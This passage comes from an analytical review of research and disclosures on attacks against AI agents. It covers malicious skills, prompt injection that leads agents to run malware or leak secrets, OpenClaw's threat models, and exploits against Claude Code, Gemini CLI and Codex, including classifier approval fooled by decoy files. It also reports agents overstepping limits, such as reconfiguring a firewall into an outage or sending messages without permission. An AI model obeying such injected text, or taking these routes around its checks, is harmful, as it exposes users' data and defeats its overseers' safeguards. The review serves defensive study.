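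Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of how much the middle factor, selection, matters. On OpenClaw, the rewritten skills were selected in 73.0% of trials on average, and the payload-less skills achieved full theft in 49.9%, which gives a product of 36%. SkillJect's skills, which were not designed to win selection, were chosen in only 28.2% of trials on the same agent, and using that rate lowers the product to 14%. Neither product is an estimate of real risk, because the studies used different skills and tasks, and a description tuned for selection might make a skill easier to detect. The risk to a user could also exceed the rate for a single task, since an installed skill stays in place and can act on later tasks.

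### Running malware as the measure of success

In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) define a successful attack as one that gets the agent to run malware. Their injected text contains an encoded malicious program and instructions to decode and run it. If the agent complies, the program connects back to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker issue commands. The team counted a success when that connection arrived, so no judge had to interpret the agent's words.

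They tested 18 models as agents with terminal access and delivered the text in three attacks. In direct injection, the agent received it as a user's prompt. In the retrieval attack, they hid it in a document that the agent looked up while answering an ordinary question. In the third attack, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it. None of the attacks needed an operating-system flaw. The agents had an ordinary user's permissions, so "complete computer takeover" is a slight overstatement. The connection gives the attacker control of that user's account, but full control of the machine would normally take a further step.

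For each route, Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each up to three times. They called a model vulnerable if any of these 18 trials succeeded. By this rule, 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to direct injection, 83.3% to the retrieval attack and 100% to requests from another agent. These are shares of models, and can be much higher than the share of attacks that succeed. If every trial had an independent 5% chance of success, the repeated-trial formula gives

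$$1-(1-0.05)^{18} \approx 60\%,$$

so a group of models that each resisted 95% of attacks would, on average, score about 60% on this measure.

The models in this study were far weaker than that. The paper's detailed results show the malware running for about 74% of the combinations of model and prompt under direct injection, 58% under the retrieval attack and 81% when another agent made the request. But the any-trial rule hides large differences between models. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the malware for one of the six prompts under direct injection and one under the retrieval attack, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ran it for all six in both cases. Both models get the same mark. The same detailed results allow us to apply stricter rules:

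| A model is vulnerable if | Direct injection | Retrieved document | Request from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of six prompts works | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| at least four of six work | 77.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| all six work | 38.9% | 44.4% | 16.7% |

Under the strictest rule, requests from another agent go from the most dangerous route to the least dangerous. This affects the paper's main claim that models place special trust in other agents. The claim still holds in the sense that every model ran the malware for at least four of the six prompts on this route. But for most models, at least one prompt failed, and the same prompt failed for half of them. It is unclear whether a prompt counted as working if it succeeded in only one of its three runs, so the success rate per trial can't be calculated.

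An earlier version of the paper gives much lower figures. It tested 17 models with one malicious command and found 41.2% vulnerable to direct injection, 52.9% to the retrieval attack and 82.4% to requests from another agent. The figure for direct injection more than doubled in the later version, although the definition of harm stayed the same. The extra prompts and runs may not explain the whole increase, because the models and parts of the method also changed.

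The any-trial rule is suited to testing whether a patient attacker could eventually find a prompt that works, but it is a poor guide to how often a given poisoned document would succeed. The retrieval attack also skips the step of getting the agent to find the malicious text, because the team placed the text so that the agent would be likely to retrieve it.

A smaller test in the same paper combined an attack on the model with a conventional software flaw. The team replaced the terminal with a tool that should only check whether another computer responds, and tried it with three models. Direct injection and the retrieval attack still worked, because the models passed the tool an address with an extra command attached, and the tool ran both. Running unchecked text as a command is a conventional flaw, which a developer could fix without changing the model. The attack through another agent failed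 on all three models because the second agent extracted only the address, but it worked again with a more flexible tool.

### Declared intent and verified execution

Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful earlier, when the agent says it will run a malicious command. They took 471 Linux commands from a public library of test attacks and had each of six language models write an innocent-sounding description for every command, which gave 2,826 skills. Each skill presents its command as a required preparation step. They then asked two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of these skills. The agents could run commands without asking for approval.

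A run counts as exploited if the transcript shows the agent's intention to execute the command or confirmation that it did. Three small language models judged the runs by majority vote, which put the exploited share at 95.5% of Gemini CLI's 2,816 completed runs and 71.6% of Qwen Code's 2,813. Correcting for clear statements of intent that the judges had outvoted raises these rates to 96.1% and 74.0%. A separate check found evidence that the command had executed in one of the 5,629 runs. The paper doesn't identify the agent in that run, but the verified rate is zero for one agent and below 0.04% for the other.

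Yang and colleagues attribute the near-absence of verified executions to their test setup. They stopped each run after 120 seconds and used a sandbox that largely prevented changes, so they think an agent would typically announce the command and be cut off before finishing it. In their view, the security breach occurs once an attacker manipulates the agent into deciding to comply. They treat verified execution as a lower bound.

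This is a defensible definition for a study of how agents make decisions, and the paper is open about the difference. The explanation for the missing executions is less satisfying. Yang and colleagues justify the 120-second limit by saying that in preliminary runs both agents had time to read the skill and either invoke the command or decline it. Some of the commands, such as one that reads a system file, should take a fraction of a second. One of the two checks was also supposed to log commands as the agent invoked them, although some agents' sandboxes bypass it. The agents may rarely have started the command, or the checks may have missed it when they did. Either way, we can't tell how many of the announced commands would have run with more time and fewer restrictions.

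Intent is also harder to judge than a connection to a server. One judge marked 94.8% of Qwen Code's runs as exploited, another 72.3% and the third 22.4%, and overall they agreed no better than chance. Qwen Code often mentioned the preparation step and then moved on to the web app without clearly committing to either course. One of the researchers labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes, and those labels gave an estimate of 70.9% for Qwen Code (95% confidence interval 65.6–75.7%). This supports the majority vote as a measure of declared intent, but not of execution. A stronger model, tried as a tie-breaker, agreed less well with the human labels because it tended to judge what eventually happened rather than the declared intent.

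SkillJect's rule falls between these extremes. It counts an attack as successful if the agent runs the hidden script, even if not all of the intended harm follows. Liu and colleagues require the stolen data to arrive, and Lupinacci and colleagues a working connection. A skill that gets an agent to announce a command and then stall would succeed under only one of these four rules.

### What "excluding malware" would remove

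The phrase has at least three plausible meanings, and they affect the three studies very differently.

| What the exclusion leaves out | Payload-less skills | Computer takeover | Skill-file risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the text or files that the agent reads | nothing | everything | everything |
| Attacks that end with an attacker's program running | code execution, but not theft | everything | at most one verified run; unclear for declared intent |
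| Malware that gets in without misleading a model | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Liu and colleagues use the first meaning, which keeps all their results but excludes the other two studies entirely. The third meaning would exclude none of the results, because every attack here depends on a model acting on text it should not have trusted, but it would exclude cases like the malicious software package in Dehghantanha's survey.

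Even under the first meaning, papers can disagree about what counts as code. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts code-level attacks outside its main scope but keeps malicious instructions in SKILL.md, including those hidden in script comments. A shell command written into the instructions could therefore be in scope for that paper, while Liu and colleagues would class it as an explicit payload. Yang and colleagues describe placing their commands in the skill's instruction file, but some of the transcripts they quote show the agent finding the command in a separate script, and whether a command is in scope could depend on which file it was in.

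The second meaning would change the ranking of models in the payload-less study. With both goals included and an equal number of trials for each, MiniMax-M2.7 has the highest average attack success rate at 50.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 mini at 46.3% and GLM-5 at 39.2%. Without code execution, the rates are 62.1% for GPT-5.4 mini, 52.5% for GLM-5 and 36.0% for MiniMax-M2.7, which goes from looking the most vulnerable to looking the safest.

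## OpenClaw: components taken as trusted and reports ruled out of scope

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. Its owner sends it requests through a messaging app such as Telegram or Discord, and it can read and write files, run shell commands, browse the web and send messages on the owner's behalf. A program called the gateway receives incoming messages, checks who sent them and applies the owner's settings. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), the project began in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026, making it the site's sixth most-starred project. It also had over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 46 of them rated high or critical.

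Researchers who study OpenClaw have to decide which of its components to trust. Its maintainers have to do the same when they judge which security reports from outsiders describe a vulnerability. These decisions differ so much that an attack can be a main result in a study even though it doesn't count as a vulnerability under the project's rule.

### Four accounts of one attack surface

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, trust the largest part of the system. Their trusted computing base includes the hardware, the host operating system, the model and its weights, and the agent's kernel, a small core that manages memory, plans tasks and runs tools. They consider three attackers: one who plants content for the agent to read, one who distributes tampered plugins, and a malicious user of a shared installation who tries to break out of their area. They exclude tampering with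 the model's weights, automated searches for text that steers the model, hardware side channels (leaks of secrets through physical traces such as timing), network-level denial of service, and social engineering outside the agent.

Pirch and colleagues trust much less. They compare the harness to an operating system's kernel, which has to enforce limits whatever a careless user does, and the model to that user. Their attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings, and can send it messages or plant something in a skill, file or website it uses, but has no direct access to the host. They assume that pairing, which gives a new sender permission to talk to the agent, works properly. They exclude complex chains of attacks and the web page for managing the agent.

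In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) specify no attacker. They collected security concerns that users and developers posted publicly, and counted a weakness if a post gave evidence of it.

OpenClaw's documentation assumes a single owner or a team whose members trust one another. According to its *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, and anyone who can edit the gateway's settings on the host counts as a trusted operator. *Security* states that, by default, the gateway on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from that computer, and most chat channels reply to unknown senders with a pairing code.

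| Account | Trusts | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | hardware, host, agent kernel, model weights | planted content, tampered plugins, malicious users of a shared installation | weight tampering, side channels, network denial of service, outside social engineering |
| Pirch and colleagues | hardware, the pairing step | messages, skills, files and websites, with the model assumed to give way | direct access to the host, the management web page, complex chains |
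| Akhond and colleagues | no component by assumption | any concrete OpenClaw weakness that a public post gives evidence of | vague posts, private reports |
| OpenClaw project | host, settings, skill folders, people allowed to message the agent | bypasses of login, policy, sandbox or another documented limit | prompt injection alone, hostile users sharing one gateway |

Deng and colleagues trust the model's weights and Pirch and colleagues distrust the model, but these positions are compatible. Deng's team assume that nobody has tampered with the model, and they still expect planted text to mislead it. The two teams disagree about the kernel. One attack in the operating-system study, which worked on OpenClaw, gets the agent to replace parts of its own code so that it runs without its security measures after a restart. Deng's threat model excludes this attack because it assumes that attackers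 cannot compromise the kernel.

Their exclusions also depend more on an attack's route than on its outcome. They exclude denial of service over the network, but in one of their demonstrations the agent runs a chain of scripts that uses up the machine's resources. In another, a user asks for a basic security check, and the agent goes on to change the firewall and restart services until nobody can reach the system. This is a serious failure, but an attack success rate could not include it because there was no attacker. The demonstrations show that such outcomes are possible but don't measure how often they occur.

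### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation that runs many tools in sandboxes. Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The team wrote 16 attacks in five groups to test whether an agent controls the commands it runs, keeps users and skills apart, stays inside a sandbox, limits outside communication, and protects its logs.

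They ran each agent in a virtual machine and restored a clean copy before every test. A monitor in the operating system watched for the target event, such as a write to a protected file, so the result did not depend on the agent's own report of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of three trials, a rule that favours the attacker.

With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, all 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and 7 each on IronClaw and Nanobot. Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user retrieves a secret that another user gave the agent, and in the other, the agent sends an unsolicited message to a third person. The team chose the attacks to cover known defences, so the 16 successes on OpenClaw show which protections it lacks, not how often a real attacker would succeed.

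The agents also had different sandboxing settings. Sandboxing is off by default in both OpenClaw and Nanobot, but Pirch and colleagues turned it on only for Nanobot, whose documentation recommends it. All five sandboxing attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and failed on Nanobot. This part of the comparison therefore reflects the settings more than the quality of the two programs, although Pirch and colleagues reasonably argue that typical users keep the defaults and that security should not require expert configuration.

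The choice of model mattered more than the team suggests. The team says its attacks target the harness and depend little on the model, and it repeated them on two of the agents with three other models.

| Model | Successes on OpenClaw | Successes on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 16 | 6 of 12 |

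Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, which lacks the relevant features. IronClaw's results barely change with the model, which supports the claim that these weaknesses come from the harness, but OpenClaw's results change a great deal. With GPT-5.5, all five sandboxing attacks failed even though OpenClaw had no sandbox running, so the model must have stopped them. That protection could be fragile. The team didn't rework the attacks for the new models, except for one that succeeded on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

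### What users and developers report

Akhond and colleagues began with more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026. Two language models both flagged 1,218 of the posts, and human reviewers kept 162 of those. The team also collected 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180. Annotators then labelled the combined 342 reports with entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could receive several of these labels, and the annotators assigned 521 in total.

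The largest group was access (35.3%), which covers problems such as weak logins and excessive permissions. Exposure of sensitive data came next (18.4%), followed by injection (16.7%) and running untrusted code (11.7%). The remaining labels covered stored secrets, networks, runaway resource use, and monitoring.

The 16.7% figure doesn't measure how many of the reported problems a study of semantic attacks would cover, because a label identifies a weakness, not how an attacker reached it. The injection group has only 87 labels, and some of these are for ordinary failures to check input. But prompt injection could also be behind reports in other groups. If an email led the agent to reveal a password, for example, annotators might well have put the report under exposure.

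The percentages also depend on who posts and where. Reddit posts received two labels each on average and GitHub issues about one, so Reddit supplies 63% of the labels. OpenClaw asks people to report vulnerabilities by private email and not to post them before a fix, which probably keeps some of the most serious flaws out of the public issues. To test the filter, Akhond and colleagues checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant, but the miss rate could still be up to about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the roughly 24,000 rejected posts would include about 360 missed reports, more than twice the number found. They call their counts lower bounds and don't claim that every report describes an exploitable flaw.

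Some reports involve no attacker. One user complained that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another found that the agent had spent six hours repeating failed attempts and used about two million tokens. Users regard these as security problems, and a study restricted to attacks would miss them.

### One email under the project's rule

OpenClaw's documentation lists "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass" among the reports that maintainers commonly close without action. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security page also allowed reports of prompt injection that bypassed an approval step or another documented boundary.

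The *Execution (AML.TA0005)* part of OpenClaw's published threat model lists direct and indirect prompt injection as threats and gives poisoned emails as one route. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content but describes them as soft guidance that an adaptive attacker can erode. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends strong models, citing attack success rates as low as 0.5% in a competition that required concealment, but warns that adaptive attackers have exceeded 80% against the best defences. The project advises limiting who can talk to the agent, then limiting what the agent can do, and assuming throughout that somebody can manipulate the model.

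Suppose a stranger sends the planted email about last month's invoices to an owner whose OpenClaw agent summarises new mail every morning. The owner has kept the default settings, so the agent runs commands on the host with no sandbox or approval prompt. The agent follows the email's instruction, finds the invoices in the owner's documents and sends them, using only permissions it already had. The stranger did not log in, no policy forbade the message, and there was no sandbox to escape, so under the rule maintainers would close a report of this theft without action.

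Now suppose the owner had turned on the sandbox and confined the agent's tools to one working folder, with the invoices outside it. The same email misleads the model in the same way, but this time a flaw in the sandbox lets a tool read files outside the folder, and the invoices again go to the stranger. This is a boundary bypass, so the report is in scope, and the maintainers can repair the flaw. After the repair, the email might still mislead the model, which could still send out whatever is in the working folder.

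The owner loses the same files both times, but only the second theft counts under the rule. The number of thefts in scope can therefore rise while the owner's risk falls. If 100 such emails caused 20 thefts with the sandbox off, none would count as a vulnerability. If turning the sandbox on stopped 18 of those thefts and a flaw let the other two through, both would count. An agent with few enforced limits gives an attacker little to bypass, so it can have few vulnerabilities under this kind of rule and still be very unsafe to use.

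The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (5 May 2026) is a real example of the second case. OpenClaw lets the model change some of the gateway's settings through a dedicated tool, and a guard is supposed to stop it from changing the sensitive ones. The guard relied on a handwritten list of forbidden settings, but developers had since added sensitive settings that were not on it. A model influenced by an injected prompt could change how the agent ran commands or forwarded passwords, and the changes could survive a restart. The project rated the flaw high severity. Version 2026.4.23 fixed it by replacing the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones.

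The project accepted prompt injection as part of this mixed chain because the next step crossed a limit that the project had promised to enforce. The same outcome reached another way might not qualify. One of the 16 attacks by Pirch and colleagues instructs the agent to edit its own configuration file and disable security measures. They tested version 2026.4.15, which still had the faulty guard. If the agent made the change through the guarded tool, the test exploited the flaw described in the advisory. If it edited the file from the shell, it may not have bypassed any protection, since commands run on the host by default. Pirch and colleagues would count either as a success.

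Most of their other attacks would be less likely to qualify under the rule. In 11 of the 16, the attacker is another user who already has permission to message the agent. OpenClaw does not support sharing a gateway with hostile users, and its maintainers close reports that assume them. Some of the results are documented defaults, since agents outside a sandbox can read every session on their gateway and send messages to other conversations. Of the other five attacks, four come through skills and one through a planted file. The project tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code, and a planted instruction is prompt injection. A strict maintainer could probably close reports of nearly all 16 attacks.

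Applying OpenClaw's assumption of a single trusted group to the other three agents shows how much the results depend on it, although nobody has proposed that those agents should adopt it. The table leaves out attacks that did not apply to an agent.

| Agent | All attacks | Attacks by another user | Attacks through a skill or file |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 6 of 11 | 5 of 5 |
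| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

Seven attacks succeeded against each of IronClaw and Nanobot. If attacks by other users are excluded, none succeeded against IronClaw, while Nanobot fails every remaining test. Only one test remains for IronClaw, but the difference still suggests that someone who runs an agent alone needs a different figure to choose between the two than someone who shares one with strangers.

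### The case for a narrow scope

A study that counts only semantic attacks and a project that rejects reports that show only prompt injection both separate the model's mistakes from flaws in ordinary software. Although their policies seem opposite, their reasons for making this distinction are much the same.

One reason for the separation is to isolate the model's weakness, which a combined rate obscures. When the OpenClaw tests were repeated with the same harness but different models, the number of successful attacks ranged from 5 to 16, so the original figure of 16 was partly due to Qwen. A semantic-only scope does not isolate the model completely, though, because whether obeying an email does any harm depends on the agent's permissions, which are part of the harness.

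The separation also assigns responsibility. OpenClaw's maintainers can repair a faulty guard, but they can't retrain the models that their users connect. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, a report that a model obeyed an email could stay open forever. The advisory on the settings guard, by contrast, led to a specific change in a specific version. Maintainers can also close a report without ignoring the problem. Akhond and colleagues describe a public issue in which poor records made prompt injection hard to detect, and the fix improved the agent's logging.

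This argument works less well for the defaults. The maintainers chose to let commands run on the host without approval and to leave the sandbox off unless the owner turns it on. They say they intentionally left out approval prompts because the agent serves a single trusted user, and this does make the agent more convenient. But it leaves owners responsible for limiting the damage, and many are poorly equipped to do that. The built-in Gmail connection handles each message in a separate session but leaves the agent's tool permissions in place. The project advises owners to send untrusted mail to a second agent with restricted tools. Among the 543 pieces of security advice that Akhond and colleagues extracted from Reddit comments, the most common were to restrict permissions (27%) and to isolate the agent (17%). They take the repetition as a sign that users are making up for missing safeguards.

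The third reason for excluding a component is that engineers already have methods for finding familiar flaws, such as weak logins and exposed servers, so research on agents can add more by studying what is new. Pirch and colleagues exclude the management web page for this reason. The Reddit and GitHub reports partly support the argument, since standard software categories fit them well and access problems are the largest group. But the reports also suggest that people who deploy agents often don't apply the standard methods. One Reddit post claimed that more than 900 gateways were exposed and leaking keys and chats. The figure is unverified, but exposed gateways are the kind of weakness that a study may leave out because engineers already know how to prevent it.

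### The case against it

In the invoice example, the owner's loss is the same whether the agent had permission to read the files or escaped a sandbox to reach them. This is the plainest objection to the distinction, and a good reason not to present a count of vulnerabilities, or a semantic-only success rate, as a measure of overall risk. It is a weaker reason to abandon the distinction, because equal losses can need different repairs. If loss were the only test, the security check that ended in an outage would also count, and the result would no longer be a rate of attacks.

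The more serious objection is that the agent may be the attacker's route to the host. A semantic-only study might stop when the model obeys, or exclude any trial with a conventional second step. It would then miss the changes to the gateway that outlast the conversation, which made the attack on the settings guard so damaging. A conventional audit could also miss the attack by assuming that only the owner operates the tool. The guard restricted the model itself, so testers who assumed a well-behaved model would have had little reason to examine it.

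With OpenClaw's defaults, the route may not need a second flaw. The agent's shell normally runs with the permissions of the account that runs the gateway, and that account can usually edit the gateway's settings. The project treats anyone who can edit those settings as a trusted operator. If that rule is taken literally, a stranger whose email steers the shell could gain an operator's powers without bypassing anything. Attacks on OpenClaw's code and configuration succeeded with some models, which suggests that the danger is real with those models, but they failed with GPT-5.5, and all of them came from users who could already message the agent. A proper test of the route would use emails from strangers, several models, and each setting of the sandbox and approval rules, and would record whether the model obeyed and how far the attack got.

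## Coding agents: injected instructions that end in code execution

A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands. Many projects run one automatically on GitHub, a site where developers keep and share code. When a stranger opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change), an automated workflow starts the agent on a temporary machine, and the agent reads what the stranger wrote. That machine often holds secrets (passwords and access keys the workflow needs). Like the sender of the planted email, the stranger can put instructions in text the agent will read, but this agent can run code and nobody is watching it.

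OpenClaw's maintainers would accept a report of such an attack only if the attack got past a documented limit. Two disclosures from July 2026 show that this test can be hard to apply. In one, a security company attacked the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own code. In the other, a research institute got two coding agents to run a harmful program during a security review.

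### Attacks on the vendors' own workflows

Elad Meged works for Novee, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). He attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. According to Novee (2026), he found cases in all three where one component marked as safe something an attacker could influence, and another component then used it with greater authority. He kept the settings that the vendors ship or recommend, so they couldn't blame careless users, as Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

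Attacks on Claude Code succeeded three times, each time after Anthropic had fixed the previous flaw. The harness ran 23 checks on commands, but these treated one part of a Git command as harmless text. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, treated that part as the location of a program and ran the program. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the shell, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically.

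The third route went through Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that Claude Code's web tool had approved the entire site in advance. An attacker who got text into the agent's context could make the agent request files from the attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so the agent's requests could encode stolen data in the download counts. The user saw no permission prompt, and the operator's restrictions on tools did not apply.

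Codex failed differently because its workflow ran the agent twice in a shared workspace, with more privileges the second time. Injected text could get the first run to write instructions into AGENTS.md, which holds standing guidance for the project, and the second run loaded them as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says that "in every case, prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism" and that the actual vulnerabilities lay in how the harness made trust decisions. He must have meant the workflow attacks, because Novee's announcement also includes a Gemini CLI exploit that needs no model. A workflow attack succeeds only if the model obeys the injected instructions and the harness allows the resulting action. Preventing either would stop the attack, so a successful run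 doesn't show which is the "actual" vulnerability. Meged's answer is a judgement about which one engineers can fix. It seems a good judgement, since each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole he had reported. But he soon found another way in, and none of the patches is evidence that the model had become less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's issue.

### Two flaws in one Google advisory

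Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, covers a conventional attack and a mixed chain under one identifier. Google published it on 24 April 2026 and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Both flaws affect headless mode, in which the agent runs without a user present.

The first flaw was that Gemini CLI, when run in a headless workflow, automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded the settings it found there. If the folder came from a stranger's pull request, malicious settings could make the machine run the stranger's code. This attack doesn't involve the model, and it matches the description of the exploit Novee calls deterministic, which works before the model has processed its first task.

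An attacker can exploit the second flaw only through the model. Gemini CLI has a mode that runs tools without asking for approval, and operators could supply a list of allowed commands. Google recommended a strict list for workflows that read issues from strangers. In this mode, however, the harness did not enforce the details of the list, so permission to run one harmless command became permission to run any command. An injected instruction could then lead to code execution.

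Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws. Gemini CLI now requires explicit trust before it loads a folder's settings, and it applies the list of commands in every mode. Google accepted that the first change would break some workflows. It rated the advisory as a whole 10.0, the maximum severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

A study of semantic attacks would miss the first flaw, and agents other than Gemini CLI have similar flaws. Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* (2026) describes one in Anthropic's GitHub workflow. An attacker could put a configuration file in a pull request, and when a privileged user triggered the workflow, the harness started the tool server named in that file without approval. The server could run commands with access to all the workflow's secrets. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported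 eight flaws involving Git settings across seven coding agents. The flaws let a project that a developer had received run commands through the agents. Four had no patch at the time. An agent could resist every injected instruction in a test set and still have flaws like these.

### A security review that runs the attacker's program

The second disclosure has no such flaw. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published their exploit on 8 July. They wanted to know what happens when someone asks a coding agent to check an outside library for security problems, a use that Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise.

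Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations, and added a few files. A passage in the README recommends a script for security testing. The script refers to well-known checking tools but also launches a hidden malicious program. To make that program look harmless, they included the source code of a genuine checker with a matching name and copied pieces of its text into the malicious program. Nothing in geopy itself calls the script or the program.

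Milanov and Khlaaf then asked each agent to perform security testing on the folder. Claude Code ran in "auto mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In both settings, an AI classifier decides which actions can run without a person's approval. The agents read the README, inspected the script and the program, concluded both were safe, and ran the program. The attack was built for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

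In some runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code. A test that scored only whether a model noticed anything suspicious would have passed these runs.

The attack assumes that someone has already tampered with the library, either its own maintainer or an outsider who has compromised it. Milanov and Khlaaf cite recent cases of both. If a firm automatically asks an agent to review each update, it could trigger the attack with nobody present.

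The wording of the request may matter more than the paper acknowledges. The paper describes the agents as merely reviewing source code, but "perform security testing" invites an agent to run tests, and running the project's own security script is a natural way to comply. An instruction to read the code and run nothing might produce far fewer successful attacks, but the paper doesn't report a comparison.

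In its summary of the exploit, the AI Now Institute claims that any mitigations engineers commonly deploy will fail to protect against the attack, and advises organizations not to use agents in cyber defence or critical infrastructure. The exploit shows that classifier-based approval can fail in two widely used products, but it doesn't test the other mitigations. Milanov and Khlaaf raise reasonable concerns that sandboxes have had flaws and that people who must approve every action stop paying attention, but their exploit ends once the program runs and doesn't include an attempt to escape a sandbox.

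In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that no model update will remove the weakness but rejects the broader conclusion. He blames setups that put untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in a single process, protected only by a classifier. His explanation fits the evidence better. An agent that reviews a library on a disposable machine with no secrets and no network connection might still run the program, but the attacker would gain much less.

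### Separating the steps

The table divides the attacks into steps. It combines the second and third attacks on Claude Code because the harness approved too much in advance in both.

| Attack | Semantic steps | Conventional steps | Limit that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first attack | a planted issue misleads the agent | the checks pass a Git command that runs a program | command checks |
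| Claude Code, later attacks | planted text misleads the agent | the harness approves a read command or a whole website | tool permissions |
| Gemini CLI, folder settings | none | the harness loads hostile settings, which run code | folder trust, which headless mode granted automatically |
| Gemini CLI, command list | a planted issue misleads the agent | the harness ignores the operator's list | list of allowed commands |
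| Codex, shared file | planted text misleads the first run, and the file misleads the second | the two runs share a workspace | separation between the runs, if the workflow had any |
| AI Now's library | the README and decoy files mislead the agent and the classifier | the attacker's program runs, but exploits no flaw | none, unless the classifier counts as a limit |

A study limited to attacks that need no software flaw would include AI Now's attack and perhaps those on Codex and the later ones on Claude Code. If it also included mixed chains, it would exclude only the Gemini CLI folder settings. A rule that required a boundary bypass would include both Gemini CLI flaws and all the attacks on Claude Code, but might exclude the other two rows.

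Most of these steps are easy to classify under the definitions. The Git flaw is conventional, because any program that passed a stranger's text to Git after the same faulty checks would have it. The approval of Hugging Face is harder to classify. Nobody would call it a flaw if a person were choosing which pages to open, but it became dangerous because a stranger's text could control which pages the agent opened. One researcher could count that attack as semantic, since the agent used a permission it already had, while another could call it a mixed chain.

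AI Now's attack is semantic by these definitions even though it delivers malware. A study that excludes malicious code in the files an agent reads would leave out this attack but include Liu and colleagues' payload-free skills.

Classifier failures are the hardest to categorize. In both the first attack on Claude Code and AI Now's attack, the harness had a check that was supposed to stop dangerous actions, and the check approved one. The main difference is that the first check was ordinary code and the second was a model. It is natural to call the first failure a bypass and the second a model mistake, because engineers can correct a faulty rule and confirm the correction, whereas a classifier that learns to reject one decoy may accept the next. But users rely on both kinds of check instead of approving each action themselves. If vendors hand more of these decisions to models, fewer failures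 will count as bypasses under this distinction, even if attacks succeed just as often.

### What the vendors accepted and declined

Google accepted both Gemini CLI reports through its Vulnerability Rewards Program, including the one that begins with prompt injection. Its advisory focuses on how the harness handled the operator's settings, and the harness was supposed to limit the agent to the recommended list of commands. The case for accepting the report on folder settings is less obvious, because headless mode trusted every folder by design and so had no trust check for an attacker to bypass. Google could have told operators to keep strangers' folders away from the agent, as OpenClaw tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code. It changed the default instead, but it still expects operators to review each workflow and decide which inputs to trust.

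Anthropic paid Meged for each round of findings. He considers this fair and doesn't question the company's good faith, but he objects to what he calls the "bounty-per-bypass model" because it treats each finding as a separate bug and implies that the matter is closed, when the same weakness remains and attackers can learn from the patch where to look next. He prefers Google's approach of announcing a change to its trust model. Handling bugs one at a time helps users know which version is safe, but it does little to prevent the next bypass.

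Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that, for Codex, OpenAI separated the jobs in its own workflow and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Other organizations have to separate the jobs in their workflows themselves. Underhill also reports that the researchers think similar workflows elsewhere may still be vulnerable.

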